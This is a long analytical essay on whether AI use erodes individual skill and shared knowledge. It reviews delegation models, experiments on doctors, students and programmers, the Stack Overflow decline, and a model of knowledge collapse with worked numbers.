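This model supports premise 1, but it does not model enfeeblement, because the loss comes from AI training on AI output while human ability stays the same. Someone who has used AI for years can go back to human work with the same effort and quality as before. So if developers kept AI output out of their training data, or found a way to train on it safely, the loss would disappear even if everyone forgot how to write. AI models have kept improving while their output has spread across the web, which suggests that any such effect has so far been smaller than the gains from other sources. The model applies to human skill only in its structure, where a choice that saves one person effort lowers the quality of something that others also use.

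*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which people's unaided skill rises with practice and declines when they use AI. AI-assisted work also loses value as more people use AI, because it all becomes similar. Suppose unaided work is worth 1 to someone in full practice and nothing to someone who has lost the skill, while AI-assisted work is worth 0.6 if hardly anyone uses AI and 0.35 if everyone does. If nearly everyone works unaided, they get about 1 each and have no reason to switch to AI. If nearly everyone uses AI, they get about 0.35 each, but they don't go back because their unaided work is now worth almost nothing. The switch is hard to reverse. With the paper's parameters, the basic benefit of AI has to rise to about 0.93 before a skilled population gives up working unaided, but must then fall to about 0.33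 before people return to unaided work.

This is a trap, but each person could get out of it alone. A person who worked unaided for long enough would recover her skill and get 1 instead of 0.35, whatever the others did. She keeps delegating because people in the model copy whoever is doing better at the moment, without looking ahead.

### Ignored benefits, poor foresight and competition

People may delegate too much for at least three reasons. They may ignore how their skills benefit others. They may misjudge their own future, or judge it correctly and lack the willpower to act on it. Or they may delegate to keep up with competitors who do.

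Formal models don't always separate effects on other people from effects on the user's own future. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), a person chooses how much AI to use by adding its current benefit to the value of the ability she retains. The model calculates the best level for society the same way but gives retained ability more weight, so that level is lower. The weights could differ because other people benefit from her ability or because she cares too little about her own future performance, and the remedies would be quite different.

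In the 1,000-person game, the only problem is that each person ignores the benefits to others. Everyone knows all the numbers and has perfect self-control. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also assumes no human error. In its model, workers who are poor at checking AI output can over-delegate through rational choice alone. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models people who rely on reasoning they couldn't reproduce themselves. Patient people in this model use less AI because they care more about their future abilities. But they still use more than would be best for everyone, because they count only what their ability will be worth to themselves, and not what it adds to a shared capacity to check AI output and train the next generation.

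Good advice can't fix this. An adviser who cares only about her client and knows everything about the 1,000-person game will correctly tell the client to drop the skill. Better advice could even make things worse. Suppose 200 people have kept the skill because they wrongly believe keeping it benefits them. They get 6 each and everybody else gets 12. If honest advisers correct the mistake and the 200 drop the skill, all 1,000 people get 8. The 200 gain 2 each, but the other 800 lose 4 each.

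Poor foresight, which Russell also blamed, mainly hurts the person who delegates. In an experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, more than 200 chess students trained for 12 weeks with an AI that gave tips at key moments. One randomly chosen group could also ask for help whenever they wanted. According to Poulidis's INSEAD Knowledge article *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, that group improved by 30% and the other by 64%. The students who could ask for help did so about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last, although they knew that it was bad for their learning. Hardly anyone else is harmed when an amateur improves less at chess, so these students were mainly hurting themselves.

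A student who clicks the button may simply care more about an easy game today than about playing well next year, so clicking alone doesn't prove weak will. But students with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many found them less rewarding. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* quotes one who told the researchers, "I want to think for myself, not use the button". She seems more likely to have failed to follow her own plan than to have changed it.

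Other people do as they intend but get the facts wrong. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much time and effort AI saves them on simple tasks, and that using AI makes the error worse. Where AI saves nothing, premise 1 is false, and someone who delegates is just making a mistake. People may also underestimate the risk of relying on AI. In Meng's model, they judge the risk of an AI failure by how often failures have occurred. Each period without failures therefore lowers the risk they perceive, so they rely on AI more, which raises the true risk. Someone who understood how the true risk builds up might not rely on AI more after such a period.

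An individual adviser could help with all of this. It could report how long a task really takes with and without AI, or warn that a year without problems proves little. It could also limit its own help for people who know they should delegate less but can't resist. Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues suggest making students wait 30 seconds for a hint, or capping the number of requests. The chess students who did better also had an AI, and the main difference was that their AI controlled when they got help. Users don't need to agree on any of this, since each student benefits from the limits even if nobody else accepts them.

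Competitive pressure combines features of both. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for three months of a premium AI subscription for their child. The parents had a reason to answer honestly, because their answers affected whether they stood to receive the subscription or money. They offered over 60% more when the share of other teenagers using AI was 80% rather than 20%. Some parents were also told about a field experiment in which students' test scores fell by nearly 20% after they lost access to the AI they had been learning with. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effects on thinking skills, but the amount they would pay hardly changed. However, 57% of them would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the parents who weren't told about the experiment.

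Follow-up experiments make it unlikely that parents simply took other families' choices as a sign of quality. Hearing that more teenagers used AI did not significantly raise parents' opinion of the product or reduce their support for a ban. But it would be too strong to say that the group as a whole was in a "trap", since 43% of the warned parents did not want a ban. The warning also had a somewhat larger effect on demand in a second version of the experiment that didn't remind parents of AI's short-term benefits, so some of the pressure may depend on what parents are thinking about at the time.

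Schelling's hockey players faced a similar choice. A helmet protects the player who wears it, but many players thought it would put them at a disadvantage. One admitted that playing without a helmet was foolish, but said he did it "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear them. As with the parents, the long-term harm falls mainly on the player himself, so his choice looks like poor foresight even though he may have judged his situation perfectly well. He accepts the harm because the other players go without helmets and he wants to stay competitive.

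Whether this is a social loss depends on what people are competing for. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) describes spending "arms races" over goods whose value depends on having more than other people. Class rank is similar. If every student uses AI to move up, the ranking may stay the same, with no benefit to offset any harm to their learning. In a market, however, people outside the competition may gain. If some translators adopt AI and cut their prices, their rivals will have to follow, but readers get cheaper translations. The rivals' loss is then no reason to stop the competition, unless it also destroys something that readers will miss later.

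Competition can also leave all the competitors worse off without any loss of skill. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms whose workers are also their industry's customers. In its illustrative numbers, replacing a worker who earns $100 saves the firm $70 and lowers spending on the industry's products by $35. In an industry of ten equal firms, the firm that automates loses only $3.50 of that spending, and its rivals lose the other $31.50. When there are very many firms, they automate twice as much as would be best for their joint profits. A monopolist would lose the full $35, so by this measure it would not automate too much. The result resembles the 1,000-person game, but preserving the workers' skills would not by itself restore the lost spending.

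Advice can help someone under competitive pressure if they overestimate that pressure. For example, an honest adviser can reassure a mother who overestimates how far her son will fall behind without the subscription. But if she is right, the best advice may be to buy the subscription and vote for the ban.

A single decision can also have all three causes. A junior lawyer who has AI draft her contracts may underestimate how much she will need the skill in ten years. She may fear that colleagues who use AI will bill more work than she does. And she probably isn't thinking about the beginners she could one day train, or the clients at other firms for whom those beginners would draft sound contracts. Only this third cause makes her choice part of the collective action problem in premise 4, and counting the contracts she delegates would not show which causes influenced her.

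## What studies show about individual skill and shared knowledge

The junior lawyer's choice affects other people only if it leaves her less skilled than she would otherwise be. Premise 2 is that delegation does this, either by letting an existing skill decay or by preventing a new one from forming. Premise 4 is that the whole population then ends up with too little skill. Researchers have tested premise 2 many times since 2023, mostly in studies lasting an hour or a few weeks. There is much less evidence for premise 4, mainly counts of posts on public websites.

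### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

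The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the AI. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. The fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors still found as many advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, per examination as before.

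Other things also changed in those months. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, with total examinations rising from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

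With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is less than they had found without any AI a few months earlier. The averages fit two explanations equally well. AI may have made the doctors 6 points worse on their own, and switching it on restored about half of that. Or the workload and the new patients may have lowered detection by 6 points without any loss of skill, and the AI added 3 points when it was on.

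Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and conclude that trials may therefore overstate the benefit of these systems. A review of 20 randomised trials, which compared examinations with AI to examinations without it, put the benefit at about 8 percentage points. If doctors who regularly use AI do worse without it than they used to, some of that difference may reflect their decline rather than an improvement from AI.

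Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and focused when it is off. A doctor who has stopped concentrating can start again the same afternoon, without having to relearn how to recognise an adenoma.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced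 doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, there was almost no difference between the results before and after AI use.

This contradicts the Polish result less than it seems to. AI never improved the experienced doctors' detection, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. The other doctors were still learning the job during the study, which lasted more than three years, so their normal progress could have hidden a loss. The results also do not rule out a modest effect. For the experienced doctors, they are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, while the Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma.

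The timing of the tests also differed. When researchers measured unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill.

Other colonoscopy studies are closer to the Norwegian result. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI came into use, and the doctors who were best at detection improved faster. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring, although doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with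 AI performed better later, but the study included only six doctors, whose natural talent may have differed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a clearer case of forgetting, which took much longer and involved no AI. In research published in 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila studied accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. If deskilling usually takes that long, a three-month study would miss most of it. Nobody has yet been able to follow ChatGPT users for a decade, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

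### Learners who let AI do the practice

Beginners who use AI may fail to acquire a skill, rather than lose one they already have. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this on nearly 1,000 school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students came from about fifty classrooms at one large school in Turkey and took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and the rest without AI.

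Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam that everyone took unaided, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor group did no better than those who had practised without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

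Judging by practice scores alone, both AI groups seemed to be making rapid progress. They used the same underlying model, but only one group could get it to give them the answers. Because the researchers assigned the two kinds of AI at random, the trial also gives good evidence that the kind of help matters.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar loss in adults who already knew how to program. In the study, 52 programmers worked on two short tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. On a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, the programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, as Lenharo reports. On average, the assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because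 some programmers spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned this skill by getting things wrong. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical AI user ran into one.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how the programmers used the assistant. Four who only had it write the code averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, nearly as much as the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the seven may have been more curious to begin with.

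A larger experiment found a smaller effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people worked on mathematics problems, about half of them with AI. On the last three problems, which everyone did alone, those who had lost their AI solved 71% and the others 77%. Those who had lost their AI may also have skipped more problems, although that difference could be due to chance. If they did skip more, some of them may have known how to solve the problems but been unwilling to make the effort without help.

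All these tests came soon after the AI session, so they don't show whether the loss lasts. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews several of them, warns that they don't by themselves establish lasting skill loss. Kallel and El Louadi are also cautious about a well-known essay-writing experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues. People who had written with AI showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and most couldn't quote from their own essays. But the experiment was small, and neuroscientists disagree about whether weaker connectivity means worse thinking.

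### Skills that people kept

In other experiments, people learned more with AI and still knew more when they no longer had it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half could use any AI tool. In an unaided test right afterwards, students without AI got 56% of the questions right, and students who could use it scored nearly 7 points higher. A week later, the students who had been allowed AI were still 5 points ahead, and they also wrote clearer and more relevant essays without it.

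Each test had only five questions, so these estimates are rough. Students who had been free to use AI were also more likely to cheat on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the extra cheating could account for about a third of those students' lead on that test.

Both these students and the Turkish ones had an ordinary chatbot with no safeguards. One possible reason for the opposite results is that about half of the undergraduates who used AI asked it to explain things, while a third had it do the work for them. The essays of those who had it do the work were much better while they had AI, but no better a week later. The subject may matter too. People can learn facts about gene editing by reading a good explanation, but they generally have to solve equations themselves to get good at solving them.

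Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with those of 13 other randomised experiments. On average, AI increased learning by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class of 100 to about seven places higher. The losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, and the gains from settings where it acted as a coach. The average may therefore reflect which settings researchers chose to test. Several of the experiments used specially designed tutors or had a teacher guiding the students, and most people who use a chatbot at home have neither.

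There is also evidence of lasting gains from a workplace. Contractor and Reyes contrast the Polish doctors with customer-support agents, who learned from their AI. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied these agents, who used a system that suggested replies during chats with customers. During unexpected outages, agents who had been using the system still dealt with customers faster than they had before they got it. An agent had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it, so she saw hundreds of examples of how to handle a complaint. A doctor who follows boxes on a screen sees where the growth is, but may get less practice at searching for it.

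Many people who use AI end up neither better nor worse at working without it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign of harm in a follow-up exercise without AI, and a small gain for participants with less education. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game better with AI's help but had no reliable advantage when they later played alone. The people who played best with AI tended to play worst alone. Even so, people who had used AI rated their own unaided play more highly than people who had never had it rated theirs.

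So premise 2 is false if it means that using AI lowers skill. It is better supported if it means only that delegating work to AI does, as opposed to asking for hints or explanations. But much of the evidence for this version comes from comparing people who chose to delegate with people who didn't. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. People who dislike hard thinking may both ask for more help and learn less, which would explain part of the difference.

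The best evidence that delegation itself weakens skills comes from the two experiments that randomly assigned different kinds of AI help, the one with Turkish students and the earlier one with chess players. In both, learners who could get help whenever they wanted it ended up less skilled than those with a more restrictive AI. How long this effect lasts is less clear. Contractor and Reyes found only two other studies that retested learners, one after a day and the other after a week, and both reported gains.

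Most of these experiments also used older AI. Participants used GPT-4 or GPT-4o in a chat window, where they still had to write the questions and use the answers themselves. Newer AI agents can carry out a whole programming task alone. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the tool they tested, because agents require even less of the user. That seems likely for people who hand over the whole task, but agents might also make better tutors.

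### Fewer public questions

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions and other programmers answer them. Anyone can read the answers for free, so the archive is a public good. Kallel and El Louadi report that R. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured the fall against comparable platforms and against regions with restricted access to ChatGPT, so it is unlikely that Stack Overflow was losing popularity for an unrelated reason.

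Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines in posting among experienced and inexperienced users. The votes that posts received did not change significantly. If only trivial questions had disappeared, the average quality of the remaining posts, and so their votes, should have risen.

The decline has continued, and Kallel and El Louadi report that activity is back to levels last seen years earlier. It is harder to say how much of the later fall is due to AI, because the original comparison relied on programmers who couldn't easily use ChatGPT, and there are now few of them.

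The evidence from Wikipedia is less dramatic. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), Liang Lyu and colleagues compared articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write with articles that didn't. Among newly created, popular articles, the similar ones lost more views and edits after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that people turn away from Wikipedia when AI offers a close substitute. It doesn't show that Wikipedia as a whole has got worse, and a complete article may not need many edits.

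### Erosion or relocation

When a programmer asks a chatbot about a bug instead of posting on Stack Overflow, the site's statistics show one fewer question, but they don't show what was lost. If the site already had the answer, the public loses only a duplicate. If the bug is new and she works out the cause with the chatbot, she learns as much as ever, but the next programmer can't read her solution. If she tells the AI to fix the bug and never looks at the result, nobody learns anything.

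Kallel and El Louadi say the central empirical challenge is telling these cases apart. They point out that the same reasoning may now take place in private chats or on companies' internal websites, where researchers can't see it. If so, the decline in questions is weak evidence about how well people can program.

But relocation may still do harm. A solution in a private chat helps strangers only if it reaches them some other way. If the developer trains the next model on such conversations, the second programmer may get the answer from the AI in seconds. That may be better for her than searching Stack Overflow, but the company that provides the answer can charge for it or withdraw it. Public knowledge can therefore shrink while individual skill stays the same, and the people who depend on that knowledge may not notice as long as the AI keeps working.

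Programmers might also use the time AI saves them on routine bugs to publish free software or write about harder problems. Kallel and El Louadi note that this could leave the public with as much knowledge as before, or more. In their view, the idea that AI erodes shared knowledge would fail if researchers found people systematically redirecting their effort in this way.

### Why individual losses don't add up to a collective one

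Suppose 1,000 engineers can restart a power grid by hand, and AI lowers each one's score on an unaided test from 90 to 80. If a score of 70 is enough to do the job, the public is as safe as before, even though a study of these engineers would find deskilling. Conversely, if employers hire fewer beginners, the number of people who can restart the grid shrinks, but a study of the working engineers would find no loss of skill.

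The losses may also fall on people whose skill others don't rely on. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and hold contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. This is good news if the public mainly needs a small number of excellent programmers.

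One explanation for the difference is that the elite competitions ban AI, so people who let it do their practice fail to qualify. An institution that tests people without AI can then maintain a supply of skilled people even as the average user gets worse. This only works for skills that are tested, and many people who have to check AI output at work have never passed such a test. The study is observational, so it can't show that AI slowed anyone down.

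### What would count as evidence

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the existing data can't settle the matter. AI companies can observe people using their products on an enormous scale, but they mostly see people using skills they already have. Experiments can measure whether people are acquiring new skills, but only in small groups, and nobody measures this across a whole population.

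Better studies of individuals are fairly easy to design. Hospitals could introduce AI at randomly assigned times and keep testing their doctors without it. A sudden change in workload would then affect hospitals both with and without AI, which would avoid the main problem with the Polish study. After a year or two, some hospitals could switch the AI off for a few months. If detection recovered within days, the doctors had probably just stopped concentrating. If it took months, they had probably lost some skill.

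To measure skill across a whole society, researchers would need to test random samples of the population without AI every few years, much as governments already survey adult literacy. The average score would matter less than the number of people skilled enough to do what others need from them. Researchers would have to supervise the tests, because in Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, both run online, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

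Emergency drills would measure what the public cares about even more directly. A grid operator could switch off its AI in a simulated blackout and time how long its staff took to restore power. If they took longer every year, that would be evidence of a decline in shared competence, whatever the cause. Drills would also detect problems that tests of individuals miss, such as competent staff who have never worked together.

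To tell whether shared knowledge is shrinking or just moving elsewhere, researchers could ask a random sample of programmers to keep a diary of every problem that took them more than an hour. The programmers would record who or what solved it, whether they understood the solution, and whether a stranger could now find it. A few thousand such diaries, repeated over several years, would be better evidence than the number of posts on any one website.

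Even a proven decline in shared competence would confirm only part of premise 4, because people might choose together to accept it. Researchers would also have to estimate how much the lost skill was worth to everyone else and how much time, effort and money it would have taken to keep.

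## A model in which more accurate AI erodes shared knowledge

People might preserve more skill if they decided together than if each decided alone. Tests and surveys can't show whether they would, but a mathematical model can show under what conditions they would. In the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), AI gives every user good advice, and later users end up worse off because of it. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut back their own learning sharply enough, the community's knowledge eventually falls to zero.

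### Two kinds of knowledge from one effort

General knowledge, such as how a disease spreads through the body, is useful to a whole community. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one person's circumstances. A good decision needs both. A doctor who has examined a patient carefully but doesn't understand the disease can't do much to help, so the model gives context-specific knowledge no value on its own. General knowledge may have some value on its own, since a doctor who knows medicine can offer basic treatment without much of an examination. The two are complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable.

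People acquire general knowledge while solving their own problems. An engineer who tracks down a rare fault gets her own system working again, and she also learns something about the software that other engineers could use. Almost all the benefit of that general knowledge goes to people who come later. The model assumes a community so large that no single person's contribution to general knowledge makes a noticeable difference, so nobody considers it when deciding how hard to work.

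AI supplies context-specific knowledge, such as which treatment to give a particular patient or which portfolio to recommend to a particular investor. In the basic model, it discovers nothing that would be useful to everyone. It therefore replaces the learning that people were doing for their own benefit, which reduces their effort. General knowledge increases effort, because the more the community knows about a disease, the more a doctor gains from studying her own patient.

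### How much effort people choose

Each person in the model makes two guesses, one about the general state of the world and one about her own situation. A guess counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth. The chance that a guess is right, *P*(*z*), depends on its precision *z*, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. This chance is 68% when the precision is 1 and 95% when it is 4.

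The stock of general knowledge, *X*, is the precision of what the community knows about the world. The precision of a person's knowledge of her own situation is

*Y* = 1/σ² + λ<sub>I</sub>*e* + τ

where 1/σ² is what she knows without trying, *e* is her effort, λ<sub>I</sub> is how much she learns from each unit of it, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice. In the simplest case, she gains 1 if both guesses are right and nothing otherwise, so on average she gets

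*P*(*X*) × *P*(*Y*) − *e*<sup>α</sup>/α.

The last term is the cost of effort, and α, which is greater than 1, determines how steeply that cost rises. She works harder until one more unit of effort would cost her as much as it brings in:

*P*(*X*) × λ<sub>I</sub> × *p*(*Y*) = *e*<sup>α−1</sup>

Here *p* is the slope of *P*, or how much a little extra precision improves her chance of being right. It falls quickly as *Y* rises, because someone who is already right 95% of the time has little left to gain. Better AI raises *Y* and so reduces effort, while a larger stock of general knowledge increases effort. The full model also multiplies the left side by a factor Δ<sub>X</sub>, the share of the total gain that depends on getting both guesses right. The externality is that the condition does not include her own contribution to *X*.

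### How the stock grows and shrinks

Each period, a new cohort inherits the stock, chooses its effort and passes on what it has learned. The stock changes according to

1/*X*<sub>next</sub> = 1/(*X* + λ<sub>G</sub>*Ie*) + Σ²

where λ<sub>G</sub> is how much a unit of effort reveals about the world in general and *I* is the number of people who pool their findings. First the cohort adds λ<sub>G</sub>*Ie* to the stock. Then the world changes by a random amount with variance Σ², and some of the old knowledge goes out of date. New diseases appear, for example, or banks invent new kinds of investment. If nobody made any effort, 1/*X* would rise by Σ² every period, so the stock would shrink for ever, though more and more slowly.

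Whether a small stock recovers depends on the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), which measures how strongly people respond to incentives. With an elasticity of 5, a 10% drop in the return on an extra unit of effort reduces effort by about 41%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the critical elasticity is 4.

Suppose a stock of shared knowledge that is already small falls to a quarter of its size. When the stock is small, the chance of being right is roughly proportional to its square root, so the benefit of effort halves. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to 1/32 of what it was. The effort needed to maintain the stock falls only to 1/16, because a changing world does less damage to a smaller stock. People now put in less effort than is needed to maintain the stock, so it shrinks again and their effort falls further. With an elasticity of 3, effort would fall only to 1/8, which is more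 than enough to maintain the stock, so it would grow back.

The stock therefore settles at a single positive level from any starting point above zero if the elasticity is below 4. Above 4, zero is also a stable resting level, a state called "knowledge collapse". There may be a high resting level as well, with a tipping point between it and zero. More accurate AI lowers the high level and raises the tipping point until they meet and disappear at a precision called the complete-collapse threshold. Beyond that threshold, the stock ends up at zero in every society, regardless of where it started.

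### A worked example

Suppose α is 1.2, which makes the elasticity 5. People gain 1 only if both guesses are right. Let λ<sub>I</sub> be 5, σ² be 1, Σ² be 0.1, and λ<sub>G</sub> times *I* be 20. These numbers are invented.

Without AI, the stock settles at about 3.9. People are right about the world 95% of the time and about their own situation 80% of the time, so they get both right about 76% of the time. Subtracting 0.07 for effort leaves a payoff of 0.69. The table shows what happens when AI of various precisions is permanently introduced to this society.

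| AI precision | First cohort's payoff | Long-run stock | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.69 | 3.9 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.74 | 3.1 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

The first cohort always gains from AI, and it gains more when the AI is more accurate. At a precision of 1, its members cut their effort by 84% and are still right about their own situations more often than before. They also inherit everything that earlier cohorts learned, so they lose nothing by making less effort. But they pass on a knowledge stock of 3.0 instead of 3.9. Payoffs fall with each cohort, and the seventh is worse off than people were before AI. In the long run, people are right about the world only 63% of the time, and good advice about their own situations doesn't make up for that.

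Moderately accurate AI does help. In this example, the long-run payoff is highest at a precision of about 0.45, and it stays higher than it would be without AI up to a precision of about 0.75, above which it is lower. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary from the Stone Center, the MIT research centre that published the model, calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot". Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that regulators might limit AI's accuracy.

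The complete-collapse threshold is about 1.02, so the society in the third row is very close to it. If AI improved by a few hundredths more, the stock of knowledge would have no steady state above zero. The long-run payoff is about 0.44 just below the threshold and zero just above it, so someone watching AI gradually improve would have little warning of the collapse.

The collapse is gradual. At a precision of 3, people almost entirely stop learning immediately, but after 100 cohorts the payoff is still 0.23, a third of what it was before AI. How many years this takes depends on how long a period is, which the model doesn't specify.

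### Why it matters when AI changes

Without AI, the tipping point in the example is about 0.00004, so even a society with very little knowledge would recover. AI with a precision of 1 raises the tipping point to about 0.3, so a society's future can then depend on how much knowledge it had before.

Suppose people use AI with a precision of 3 for 20 cohorts and then replace it with AI of precision 1. By then the stock of general knowledge has fallen to 0.44, which is above the tipping point, so it climbs back to 0.8. If they wait 40 cohorts, the stock has fallen to about 0.23, which is below the tipping point, and it continues to fall to zero after the switch. The outcomes differ even though the AI and the incentives are the same in both cases after the switch.

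Removing AI completely would still rescue the second society. Within about five cohorts the stock would be back up to 3, most of the way to its old level. This recovery is probably too optimistic, because the model assumes that every cohort can learn as well as the first one could, even if nobody has studied anything for generations. Real learners need teachers, and a society that had gone that long without studying would have none. The model represents people who don't bother to learn, but not experts who get worse or schools that close. It may also be too pessimistic about how a society collapses in the first place.

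### Harm from AI that works as intended

This decline occurs even when the AI works properly and serves only its user. Its advice is free and unbiased, with only random errors, and people know exactly how far to trust it. Given the stock of shared knowledge it inherits, every cohort does better by using the AI than by refusing it. This is the best case for individually aligned AI, yet the long-run harm grows as the advice becomes more accurate. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer (2026) concludes that "better alignment" in the narrow technical sense can't be the whole answer. He goes beyond the model and blames an economy that pays well for private predictions and badly for checking and replicating other people's work.

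The model does not quite show a collective action problem, though. What a cohort learns about the world becomes available only after its members have made their decisions. If everyone in the first cohort agreed to study harder, they would all do the extra work, but only their successors would benefit. They have no reason to agree to this unless they care about their successors. So if a cohort is a generation, each generation is harming later ones, and no agreement among its own members would fix that.

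If a period is a year or two, the same people live through many of them. In the example with a precision of 1, the first six periods bring gains and every later one brings a loss, so that after about 15 periods the total losses exceed the total gains. People who expected to be around that long would be better off if they all kept studying, but each would still prefer to leave the studying to others. Read this way, the model does support premise 4. General knowledge about software or tax law goes out of date within a few years, so this reading seems reasonable for many fields, but less so for anatomy.

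### How sharply people cut back

Kallel and El Louadi object that collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured and which they expect to vary widely. Physicians, lawyers and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability to consider, so they won't abandon their training just because a machine gives good answers. People who learn only to get a task done, with nobody checking how they do it, may stop learning much more readily. Acemoglu and colleagues largely agree. They note that minimum years of medical training keep effort from falling too far. According to the Stone Center summary, where learning is "sticky" in this way, AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it.

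The result in the worked example depends heavily on the elasticity. If α is 1.5, the elasticity is only 2. AI with a precision of 3, which destroyed the whole stock when the elasticity was 5, now reduces it from 4.8 to 1.3. The long-run payoff falls from 0.76 before AI to 0.71, a loss that few people would call a collapse.

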